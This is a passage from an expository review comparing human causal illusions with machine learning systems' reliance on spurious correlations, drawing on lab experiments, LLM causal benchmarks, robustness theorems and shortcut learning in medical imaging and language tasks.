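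In two of those experiments, participants chose which patients received the drug. They treated more than half of the patients, which left them fewer chances to see how many recovered without it. The more often they treated, the better they thought the drug worked, even after Chow and colleagues adjusted for chance differences in the outcomes each participant saw.

Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, give the clearest figures for typical human ratings. They replaced the medicine with a light on a machine that gives electric shocks, because a story about medicine might suggest that the medicine has an effect. Participants watched 32 trials with a ΔP of zero. Half of them then rated the light on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 100 (definitely causes shock), and the others used a scale from −100 (definitely prevents shock)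 to 100.

| Trials with light / trials with shock | Mean rating, 0 to 100 | Mean rating, −100 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% / 75% | 56.8 | 39.3 |
| 50% / 50% | 43.0 | 17.0 |

Two earlier studies with similarly common causes and outcomes found averages of 50.6 and 55.3 on the 0 to 100 scale. Nobody can answer below zero on that scale, so every mistake raises the average, and random answers would average 50. On the two-sided scale random answers would average zero, so 39.3 and 17.0 are better evidence of a real illusion. Answers also varied widely. The standard deviation on the two-sided scale was about 40 points, and in the 50% version a substantial number of people thought that the light prevented shocks.

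Ng and colleagues also asked people to estimate how many shocks would come in 100 observations with the light on, and in 100 with it off. In the 75% version, the average answers were 71.5 and 44.8, when both should have been 75. People underestimated the shocks without the light, perhaps because they had seen few such trials. In the 50% version, they answered 53.3 and 47.0, close to the correct 50, but still rated the light as a cause. Most of the error in that version must have arisen when people went from the frequencies to a causal judgment.

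More evidence of the same kind does not seem to help. In *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2019) compared people who saw 48 trials with people who saw 288 and found moderate evidence that the longer series made no difference to the causal illusion.

Strictly, a person who believes the useless pill works has not inferred causation from correlation, because the table contains no correlation and the belief comes from coincidences. Testing for the textbook error would mean showing people a real but confounded correlation, like the one between ice cream and water rescues, and asking whether it is causal. Still, people who see a cause when ΔP is zero seem likely to see one when it is 0.18.

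### Coincidence and superstition

Post hoc reasoning outside the laboratory often takes the same form as the pill task. Someone with a cold takes a remedy and recovers a few days later. Colds clear up by themselves, but a person who takes the remedy every time never sees what happens without it. Chow and colleagues give the herb echinacea as an example. *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion*, a 2019 study by Blanco and Matute, describes the same error with any bogus medicine used for a symptom that often goes away on its own.

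Watts and colleagues attribute such beliefs to people's focus on one cell of the table. To find out whether a full moon brings crime, one needs to count nights with both, nights with only one of the two, and nights with neither. People tend to rely on the first count, because a crime under a full moon is more memorable than a quiet night under a half moon. In a survey by Rotton and Kelly, 49.4% of college students believed that strange events were linked to the full moon. Rotton and Kelly also combined the results of 37 studies and found no sign that people behave more oddly at one phase of the moon than at another.

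The belief that vaccines cause autism shows how timing can lead people to infer a cause. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues described eight children whose symptoms had appeared within a month of the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Children usually receive that vaccine between the ages of one and two, when the first symptoms of autism typically become noticeable. Many parents would therefore see symptoms follow the vaccine even if it didn't cause them. Larger studies found no link, but in a 2008 survey 24% of people said that vaccines cause autism.

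The laboratory task seems to measure something related to these beliefs. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* cites several studies in which people who showed a stronger illusion in the task also held more superstitious, paranormal and pseudoscientific beliefs. This correlation does not show that the illusion produces the beliefs.

### Studies and charts

Most adults learn about correlations from news reports and charts, not from a series of patients. Bergstrom and West (2018), in *Why scatter plots suggest causality, and what we can do about it*, argue that charts lead even people with statistical training to infer causation. A scatter plot shows each case as a dot, placed by its values on two variables. Students learn to plot y as a function of x, and in the laboratory they put the quantity they control on the horizontal axis and the result on the vertical one.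 Bergstrom and West think readers carry this habit over to plots in which neither variable controls the other.

Bergstrom and West give the example of a chart by the property company Zillow, which showed that birth rates had fallen furthest in American counties where house prices had risen most. Zillow warned that this did not prove prices were the cause, since people who delay having children for well-paid careers might cluster in expensive places. But the website MarketWatch reported the finding under the headline "Another adverse effect of high home prices: Fewer babies". Bergstrom and West propose rotating such charts 45 degrees, so that neither variable looks like the cause.

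This is weaker evidence than the experiments on pills and drawings. Bergstrom and West had not yet tested whether ordinary scatter plots mislead readers or whether tilted ones help, and a misleading headline may reflect a wish to attract readers as much as a misunderstanding. The graduate students who saw nine false links out of ten are better evidence that the problem can persist after training, though they were judging correlations, not causes.

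### Teaching people to compare

Chow and colleagues tested whether a short lesson in scientific method would reduce the illusion. Before the task, some participants read a page explaining that clinical trials give a drug to some patients and not to others, and that equal recovery rates suggest the drug has no effect. Others also judged three invented drug companies' claims and received feedback.

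In the two experiments where participants chose whom to treat, these lessons together lowered the ratings of the useless drug by about 7 points on the scale from −100 to 100. Most of the statistical evidence suggested that the lessons worked indirectly, by leading participants to treat fewer patients and so see more of what happened without the drug. In a third experiment, 382 students watched patients whose treatment the researchers had fixed in advance. Neither lesson lowered the ratings overall, though the longer one may have reduced the influence of a high recovery rate.

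The lessons worked more directly in the experiment that showed the totals on one screen. The one-page lesson lowered ratings by about 8 points and the longer lesson by about 11, which are large drops given that the average rating was below 20. People can apparently use the idea of a control group when the four numbers are in front of them, but find it harder when they have to tally them from memory. In every experiment, participants who saw 80% of patients recover still rated the drug above zero on average, even after the longer lesson.

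Learning from experience how often patients recover anyway can also reduce the error. Blanco and Matute gave some participants a practice task that led them to expect a high recovery rate. These participants later had a significantly weaker illusion that a useless medicine worked than participants who had not done the task.

### When seeing a cause is reasonable

There is also evidence that people judge causes well. Chow and colleagues and Ng and colleagues both point out that people usually distinguish causes that promote an outcome from causes that prevent it, and that their ratings follow the strength of the relationship. People have difficulty mainly when there is no relationship. Even young children can often work out which blocks switch on a toy machine after a few demonstrations. A set of experiments that all have a ΔP of zero can detect false alarms but cannot measure how well people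 identify real causes.

Prior beliefs can also make a positive answer reasonable. Bacon and eggs do go together outside Chapman's laboratory, and Costello and Watts note that such expectations may be rational, although people apply them even when experimenters tell them not to. Similarly, nobody would normally test a new drug without some reason to think it might work.

Small samples leave room for such expectations. In the 50% version of Ng and colleagues' task, participants saw 16 trials with the light on and 16 with it off. A light that raised the chance of a shock by 20 percentage points could easily produce equal numbers of shocks in so few trials. But so could a light that lowered the chance by the same amount, so small samples alone cannot explain why the average answer was positive. Participants would need another reason to favour a cause over a preventive, and they may have had one,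 since lights on machines usually indicate something.

A third defence is that missing a real cause can be more harmful than inferring a false one. Watts and colleagues give the example of a long brown object thrashing about in a forest, which may be a snake or a branch in the wind. If the chance of a snake is 5%, a bite does 100 units of harm and a needless jump does 1, then ignoring the object leads to 5 units of harm on average and jumping away leads to 0.95. Jumping is the better policy although it is unnecessary 19 times in 20. Watts and colleagues cite an evolutionary model by Foster and Kokko (2009) in which natural selection favours a tendency to raise such false alarms whenever the occasional correct alarm brings a large enough benefit.

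This argument justifies acting as if there were a snake, which a person can do while believing that the object is probably a branch. Similarly, it may be sensible to take a cheap and harmless pill on a small chance that it works. But participants in the pill task were rating how well the pill worked, not deciding whether to take it, so a high rating was wrong whatever the pill cost.

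## The view that it depends on the training and on the question asked

A third view holds that "AI systems" is too broad a class to be called prone or not prone to mistaking correlation for causation. A program that scores hospital patients, a chatbot trained on medical journals and a robot that learns by trial and error receive different kinds of evidence and answer different kinds of question. People's performance also varies with the question, since a person can do badly at rating a useless pill and well at deciding whether to take it, or the reverse. Most of the researchers whose work supports this view were not comparing machines with people, so the case for it has to be assembled from separate studies.

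### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted and low-risk patients treated at home. A neural network made the best predictions. In 86% of pairs made up of one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the patient who died, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

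Another system in the project produced rules that people could read, and one rule was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but pneumonia patients with a history of asthma died less often than others in the data because hospital staff usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers feared that the neural network had learned this pattern and others like it that nobody could see, so they chose logistic regression for use with patients despite its lower accuracy.

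Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they all receive intensive care, but 20% would die at home. A model that predicts a 5% risk for them is correct, and a manager could safely use it to forecast next year's deaths if the same care continues. But if the hospital sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8%, patients with asthma lose the intensive care that kept their risk low, and their deaths rise from 50 to 200 in 1,000. The model estimates P(death | asthma), but the hospital needs P(death | asthma, do(home)) to decide whether to send them home.

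Asthma lowered the death rate in these hospitals because it led staff to give better care, although people often cite this case as one of correlation mistaken for causation. Someone planning a change therefore needs to know both whether a relationship is causal and whether it depends on what they plan to change.

The case supports the claim that a predictor can use such a cue without making a mistake. It is less reassuring about systems that choose treatments themselves, since no doctor then decides how to act on the forecast. Even in the original project, the developers intended the models to guide admissions. Caruana and colleagues' remedy was a kind of model that shows how each factor changes the predicted risk, so that an expert can find and remove the asthma effect.

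### Causal knowledge from text

Language models are trained on text that includes the results of experiments, whereas the argument that machines learn only associations assumes that their training data contain only observations. For example, a report that patients randomly assigned to a drug recovered no faster than the others describes an intervention, even when a model learns from it by predicting the next word.

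*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, 2023) tested how much causal knowledge models had picked up in this way by giving them the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asking which was more likely to cause the other. On the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a standard collection of real examples, GPT-4 chose the right direction 97% of the time, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier method. The earlier methods analysed measurements of the two variables, whereas GPT-4 had only their names. *An Explainable AI Approach to Large Language Model Assisted Causal Model Auditing* (2023) found that GPT-4 gave the correct direction 103 times out of 110.

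The models may have memorised the answers. To test this, Kıcıman and colleagues showed GPT-4 part of the Tübingen table, and it filled in 61% of the rest, according to *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024). The older GPT-3.5 recalled 58% of the missing cells and 19% of complete rows. *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023) concludes that the table was probably in the training data, but that there is a large gap between how much the models memorised and their overall accuracy.

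Amit Sharma, one of Kıcıman's co-authors, later helped to strengthen the objection. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025), Srivastava, Nagalapatti, Sharma and colleagues tested language models on causal diagrams from a widely used collection that dates from the 1990s. Given only the name and variables of a small medical diagram called Asia, a model reproduced every arrow. It reproduced none of the arrows in four diagrams that scientists had published more recently.

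In a second test in the same work, a model built each diagram step by step. Srivastava and colleagues scored the results by F1, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found, and equals 1 for a perfect answer. The model scored 0.93 on Asia and 0.54 on a new diagram about Alzheimer's disease. Memory probably explains part of that difference, but the new diagram was also harder. The five experts who produced it disagreed substantially, and it includes any arrow that at least two of them drew. The model could not recall this diagram, so its score of 0.54 suggests that some of its knowledge carries over to new cases. Combining the model's diagram with the PC algorithm, which works from data, raised the score to 0.67.

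Feng and colleagues studied two smaller models, OLMo and BLOOM, because their training text is public. "Smoking causes lung cancer" appears 13,652 times in OLMo's training text, and "lung cancer causes smoking" appears 99 times. Both models were more accurate about relationships that the text mentioned more often. This correlation doesn't establish that repetition improved accuracy, since much-discussed relationships may simply be easier. Feng and colleagues therefore invented 100 causal relationships between things with names like "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted each into documents up to 1,000 times, and trained OLMo further on those documents. Accuracy again rose with the number of mentions, which is good evidence that repetition was responsible.

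A few mentions of a causal relationship in the training text may not be enough for a model to recall it. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that models did no better on relationships that appeared in their training text than on ones that did not, and notes that reliable memorisation takes more than 100 repetitions. Recall is also limited by when a model was trained. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), Alderete, Benthall and colleagues cite work in which models did much worse on causal questions that arose after their training. By contrast, *DMCD* (2026) tested a causal-discovery method that uses a language model and found no evidence that the method relied on memorised diagrams.

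Memorisation matters less than it might seem to the question of who mistakes correlation for causation, because a model that repeats the finding of a clinical trial has a sound basis for its claim, just as a person who read about the trial would. But training text also contains people's mistakes. Feng and colleagues found that correct causal statements outnumbered incorrect ones by about 12 to 1 on exact matches, but the incorrect ones included reversals such as "lung cancer causes smoking", which few people believe. The ratio could be much worse for popular errors, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism.

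A score of 97% on the test of causal direction also does not show that a model can recognise a correlation with no causal link behind it. Each Tübingen pair has a cause and an effect, and the model only has to say which is which, so it would lose no marks for assuming that every correlation is causal.

### Learning to experiment by watching

A system can also learn how to find causes from recordings of someone else's experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network on recordings of an expert solving causal puzzles. Each puzzle had five variables, A to E, and a new set of causal links. The expert set each variable in turn and saw what changed, then used the results to choose the best way of raising a target variable, such as E. The network took no actions during training and learned only to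 predict the expert's next move.

The researchers excluded from the recordings any case in which D affected E, directly or through other variables, although a common cause could still make the two correlate. In the test puzzles, D strongly influenced E and was often the best variable to change. The network experimented as the expert had, discovered the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. If it had learned only which variables usually matter, it would have left D alone. Its choices matched the best possible ones more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations.

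In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to experiment on exactly those five, even in combinations the recordings never included.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. In their game, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties determined which object earned a reward. The player could alter objects to find out which property. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two properties. Chinchilla could solve games in which the answer was the third property, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

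These results qualify Pearl's argument without refuting it. A learner that never acts may still have data about actions, because the recordings include someone else's interventions. But watching a new puzzle was not enough when Lampinen and colleagues kept the network from experimenting on it. The conditions were also favourable, since the puzzles were small, the expert was nearly perfect, and the researchers chose examples for Chinchilla's prompt that worked well on similar games. And a system that can experiment when a game calls for it may not habitually check before making a causal claim.

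Developers can deliberately include interventions in the training data, as Astorga and colleagues did with simulated causal systems. One of their models improved by training on simulations it wrote itself.

### What coping with change requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), two researchers at Google DeepMind, proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent which makes good decisions under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The result holds regardless of how the agent was trained.

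In their setting, an agent makes a decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and on the state of the environment. Its regret is the expected payoff it loses by not making the best decision. The shifts are interventions that fix a variable or transform its value without using other variables, such as adding five degrees to every temperature, and random choices between such interventions. If the agent has zero regret under all of these shifts, then for almost all environments its decisions are enough to work out the causal diagram and the probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff. If its regret is small but not zero, the recovered model has errors roughly proportional to the regret and may miss weak causal links.

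The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its payoff. Forecasting the weather meets this condition, but steering a car does not.
- No single decision rule is best in every version of the environment.
- The agent knows which shift has taken place, but cannot retrain after it.
- The shifts cover every relevant variable, including those the agent cannot observe.

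In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. In the two worlds described earlier, X and Y agree 80% of the time. Setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.8 if X causes Y, and 0.5 if Y causes X. Suppose the agent must guess Y without seeing either variable, and wins 2 points for correctly guessing 1 and 1 point for correctly guessing 0.

1. Call the unknown probability p = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)).
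2. Tell the agent that, with probability q, someone will set X to 1 and leave Y alone. Otherwise, someone will set Y to 0. The probability that Y is 1 is then qp.
3. Guessing 1 is worth 2qp points on average, and guessing 0 is worth 1 − qp. The agent should guess 1 once qp exceeds 1/3.
4. Start with q at 0 and raise it until the agent switches its guess from 0 to 1. At that point p = 1/(3q).

An agent that switches when q reaches about 0.42 acts as if p were 0.8, and one that switches at about 0.67 acts as if p were 0.5. Similar bets with X set to 0 show whether X affects Y at all. The full proof works backwards from the payoff to its causes, then to their causes, and so on.

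Both worlds produce the same observations, so no agent could learn the right switching point from observations alone. The theorem is therefore consistent with Pearl's view of what observational data can't provide. Richens and Everitt add that if the training data do not determine the causal model, no agent trained on them can be robust in this sense. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had some treatment. To keep judging risks well, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. Similarly, a pneumonia model that stayed accurate however hospitals allocated intensive care would need to capture the effect of that care on survival.

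*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes two criticisms. The first is that real agents have to discover through their senses that something has changed, while the agent in the theorem receives this information directly. Richens and Everitt had anticipated this point, arguing that knowing about the shift makes the task easier, so the harder task requires at least the same knowledge. The second is that the theorem concerns only behaviour. An outsider can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions, but the agent need not contain anything that works like one. This matters more for understanding how a system avoids mistakes than for predicting whether it will make them.

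Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot in a factory. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. They proved that an agent that succeeds at goals with many steps must have learned how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. For example, suppose an action has a particular result half the time, and the agent achieves every goal of up to 51 steps at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then reveal the probability of that result to within about 0.11. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned these probabilities.

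An agent can know what its actions do without knowing how the rest of the world works. Richens and colleagues point out that their agent could achieve all its goals without knowing whether one feature of its surroundings causes another. An agent therefore needs more causal knowledge to cope with new environments than to cope with new goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, showed that a similar result holds for agents that perform well on average, even if not on every goal. But even perfect performance on these goals does not generally settle counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

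None of these theorems shows that any existing system is robust enough to meet their conditions. They do suggest a way to test systems, since one that keeps performing well as its environment changes in many ways cannot be relying on correlations alone.

### The brake light

Imitation can also teach a system the wrong cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as a cause.

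Training does not correct this because the mistaken rule still matches the recorded driving closely. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver stops ten times, braking for ten frames each time. The light follows the brake by one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on two frames per stop, the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends. That makes 20 errors, so the rule is 98% accurate on the recording. On the road, a car following this rule would never begin to brake, because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

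*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as the confounder, since it makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. More information can make the problem worse. De Haan and colleagues cite driving experiments in which networks that were also given earlier moments predicted the human driver's actions better but drove worse. Their remedy is to identify which inputs cause the expert's actions. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes the same kind of confusion in robots that learned their goals from people's preferences between pairs of actions, even when they were given large numbers of preferences.

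Lampinen and colleagues' network and the driving network both learned by imitation, but only the first learned to find causes. The expert it imitated set variables to see what happened, in many puzzles with different causal links. The human driver had no reason to brake on an empty road or cover the dashboard, so the hazard and the light usually appeared together in the recordings. This contrast is the best support for the third view, because the method of learning was much the same and the difference in results came from the data. But it is little help in comparing either network with a person.

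### Where the three views disagree

The views make different predictions on three points that researchers can test:

- Do trained networks rely on misleading cues more than people do? They should if machines are especially prone to the error. If the outcome depends on training, networks with more varied data should rely on such cues less.
- Do language models infer causes more often than people who see the same evidence? The first view predicts that they do, and the second that people do so at least as often. On the third view, the answer should change with the model and the wording of the question.
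- Do language models withhold a causal claim when the data do not support it? A model limited to associations should tend to present them as causes. One that has learned from scientific writing and from experiments might say that the data cannot settle the matter, at least when the question invites that answer.

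## Do trained networks rely on misleading cues more than people do?

In studies that showed the same pictures to people and to standard image-recognition networks, the networks relied far more on surface cues that people mostly ignore. Most newer models come closer to people but don't match them. It is less clear whether the difference comes from how networks learn or from what they learn from. All the errors in this section are wrong predictions, not false causal claims.

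### Why training favours shortcuts

Training tends to give weight to any feature that reduces the error, whether or not it causes the label. Networks also tend to learn simple features before complicated ones. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a network trained on data with a true rule that is hard to learn and a misleading cue that is easy to learn.

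The true rule is exclusive-or (XOR), which works like a staircase lamp with a switch at each end. The lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. Suppose a network has to predict whether the lamp is on from the positions of the switches, whether a radio is playing, and many irrelevant facts. In 900 of 1,000 training examples, the radio and the lamp are both on or both off. In the other 100, only one of them is on.

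Neither switch alone helps predict whether the lamp is on, because the lamp is on half the time whether that switch is up or down. The network gains nothing from the switches until it starts combining the two. The radio helps immediately, so the network can start using it much sooner than the switches.

Success with the radio then weakens the pressure to learn about the switches. Under the usual measure of error, each example pushes on the weights in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer. At the start that probability is one half for every example, so the total push is 500. A network that relies only on the radio settles at 90% confidence in whatever the radio indicates:

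| | Examples | Probability of wrong answer | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio matches lamp | 900 | 0.1 | 90 |
| Radio does not match | 100 | 0.9 | 90 |

The matching examples push the network to rely more on the radio, and the others push it equally hard to rely on the radio less, so the radio's weight stops changing. Both groups still push the network towards the switches, but their total push is now 180 instead of 500. If the radio matched the lamp 990 times in 1,000, the total would be about 20.

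LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the easy cue can win completely. They train the network for about as many steps as it would need to learn XOR if there were no misleading cue. As the number of inputs grows, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and 0% on the exceptions. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The network has two layers and sees fresh examples at every training step.
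- Its weights start small, and each step uses a large batch of examples.
- The exceptions become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs, d, grows. Their share, λ, must be much smaller than 1/log d.

The assumption about exceptions matters most. In simulations with 100 inputs, the cue dominated in a run with 10% exceptions. When exceptions were common enough, the network eventually learned XOR and classified both groups correctly, although some of its neurons still responded to the cue. In a simplified version with one neuron, the true rule gains strength at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 0.40 with 10% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%. The true rule therefore takes more than four times as long to overtake the cue with 1% exceptions as with 10%.

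The result explains why a network can keep relying on a shortcut for a long time when few examples contradict it, but it does not show that people would do better. Someone who had watched the lamp and the radio for a few hundred evenings might also rely on the radio.

### Hospitals, backgrounds and word order

The best-known examples of shortcuts date from 2018 to 2020 and involve networks much weaker than current ones. These examples are still useful because the researchers worked out which cues the networks used.

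In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays, using 158,323 images from three American hospital systems. Of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 34% were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with only about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Indiana. The researchers trained one network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, then tested it on pairs of new images, one with pneumonia and one without. The network gave the higher score to the image with pneumonia in 93% of pairs from the same two hospitals, but in only 82% of pairs from Indiana.

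Much of the 93% could have come from recognising the hospital. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, would score 86%, counting ties as half. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital separately, it scored about 80% at Mount Sinai and 73% at the NIH. They also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from those two. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

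To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Score on new images from the same hospitals | Score on images from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 74% | 73% |
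| 9% / 1% | 86% | 65% |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 90% | 64% |

The better an image's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on, but not on images from Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images from there showed pneumonia, but the gap between the two columns is still far too large to be chance in the lower two rows.

A network that used the hospital as a cue was relying on a real correlation. Mount Sinai patients were more likely to have a pneumonia label, partly because most of the X-rays there came from portable machines, which are used for people too ill to travel to the radiology department. But the cue can't help doctors at Mount Sinai work out which of their own patients have pneumonia, because it is the same for all of them.

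During the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out that most published papers used COVID-free images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. A network could score well on such data by telling children from adults.

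DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network to detect COVID-19 in X-rays, following the usual approach to see what it would learn. They used 408 positive images from scientific figures and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The network did well on new images from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from Spain. Simpler networks lost just as much.

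DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues responsible. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, and these often included the markers that label the left or right side of the body. They also trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive, and the reverse. The generator altered the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also frequently added or removed markers. Finally, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's estimate of the odds of COVID-19 changed accordingly, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

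The swap is the best evidence of the three because the researchers changed the cue themselves and left the lungs unchanged. Testing at another hospital would not have been enough. DeGrave and colleagues note that networks can detect a patient's sex from X-rays even at hospitals they weren't trained on. If the disease were more common in men everywhere, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the test.

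More careful data collection can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found them in COVIDx, which computer scientists made, but not in the three collections curated by medical professionals. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of models fit for clinical use, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason for that lack.

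In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) deliberately made the background a misleading cue in their Waterbirds dataset. They placed photographed birds on new backgrounds, usually water for waterbirds and land for land birds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

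The same network had classified nearly every training image correctly, including the exceptions, but it hadn't learned a rule that worked for new exceptions. Similarly, a network that judged hair colour in photographs of celebrities was right 94.8% of the time on average, but only 41.1% in the group where it did worst. Blond men were the rarest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

Networks that process language take shortcuts too. In one standard task, they decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that networks were answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. In a widely used training set, this rule gave the right answer for 2,158 examples and the wrong answer for only 261.

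McCoy and colleagues therefore wrote sentences for which the rule fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not mean that the doctor paid the actor. They tested four networks, including BERT, which was then among the best. All four had done well on the ordinary test, but when the rule failed, they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, while guessing would have been right 50% of the time. BERT got none of the answers right when the two sentences differed only in who did what to whom.

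Other tests had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects, so the researchers mainly blamed the training examples, which had seldom required that ability. When they added 30,000 examples like those in the test, equal to about 8% of the original training set, the networks generally did very well.

### People and networks on the same test

McCoy and colleagues also gave some of their sentences to people. Ninety-five online workers got 76% right, and three linguists got 97%. The online workers were about as accurate when the correct answer was yes (75%) as when it was no (77%), so their errors did not come from the word-overlap rule. The networks nearly always answered yes, whichever answer was correct. This difference is better evidence than the overall scores that people were not using the networks' shortcut.

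People do misread sentences in other ways. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic". Some then said that Jerry had played the violin.

The best-known comparison in vision is *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The researchers made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose one of 16 categories. Four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified the same pictures.

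Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues later gave the test to vision-language models, which combine a language model with an image-processing network (*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, 2024). Many of these models use CLIP's image network, which learned from captioned pictures. The table counts only answers that matched the shape or the texture.

| | Answers that followed the shape |
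|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| Vision-language models, choosing from a list | 53–74% |
| CLIP | about 60% |
| AlexNet | 43% |
| GoogLeNet | 31% |
| ResNet-50 | 22% |
| VGG-16 | 17% |

The four older networks mostly followed the texture, while people nearly always followed the shape. Strictly, this is a difference in preference, since an image of a cat with elephant skin has no correct label, and participants were told that there was no right or wrong answer. Texture is also a good cue in ordinary photographs, where an animal with elephant skin is an elephant.

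There is some evidence that relying on texture makes a network fragile. Geirhos and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. This network followed the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the original. It was slightly less accurate than the original on undistorted pictures, but it did better on every kind of distortion except blurring.

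Later work has found problems with the test. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the original pictures. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people scored 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. People may therefore have chosen the shape in some pictures because they couldn't make out the texture, in which case 96% overstates their preference for shape.

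Kim and colleagues also object to how the test is scored. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%, although the first makes far less use of either cue. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) adds that the test shows which cue a network follows when the two conflict, not how much it depends on each in ordinary pictures. A network that chooses the texture may still have detected the shape.

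Geirhos and colleagues also tested people and networks on black silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture, and people recognised them much better than the networks did. Familiarity may explain some of this gap, because people have seen many drawings, while the networks were trained mostly on photographs.

### Experience or learning method?

None of these experiments gave people and networks the same confounded examples to learn from. The participants had spent years looking at real animals and at toys, cartoons and statues of them, which share the animals' shape but not their texture. People can also act on what they see. Someone who carries a cup from the kitchen to the garden sees it against a new background, and this kind of intervention separates a cause from the things that usually occur with it. A network trained on photographs is shown only the backgrounds that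 photographers chose. The results may therefore reflect differences in the data more than differences in how people and networks learn.

Several results support this reply. Repainting the training photographs nearly quadrupled the share of ResNet-50's answers that followed shape, with no change to the network's design. Adding counterexamples to the training data eliminated most of the word-overlap errors. When Zech and colleagues made pneumonia equally common in the training data from both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those two hospitals.

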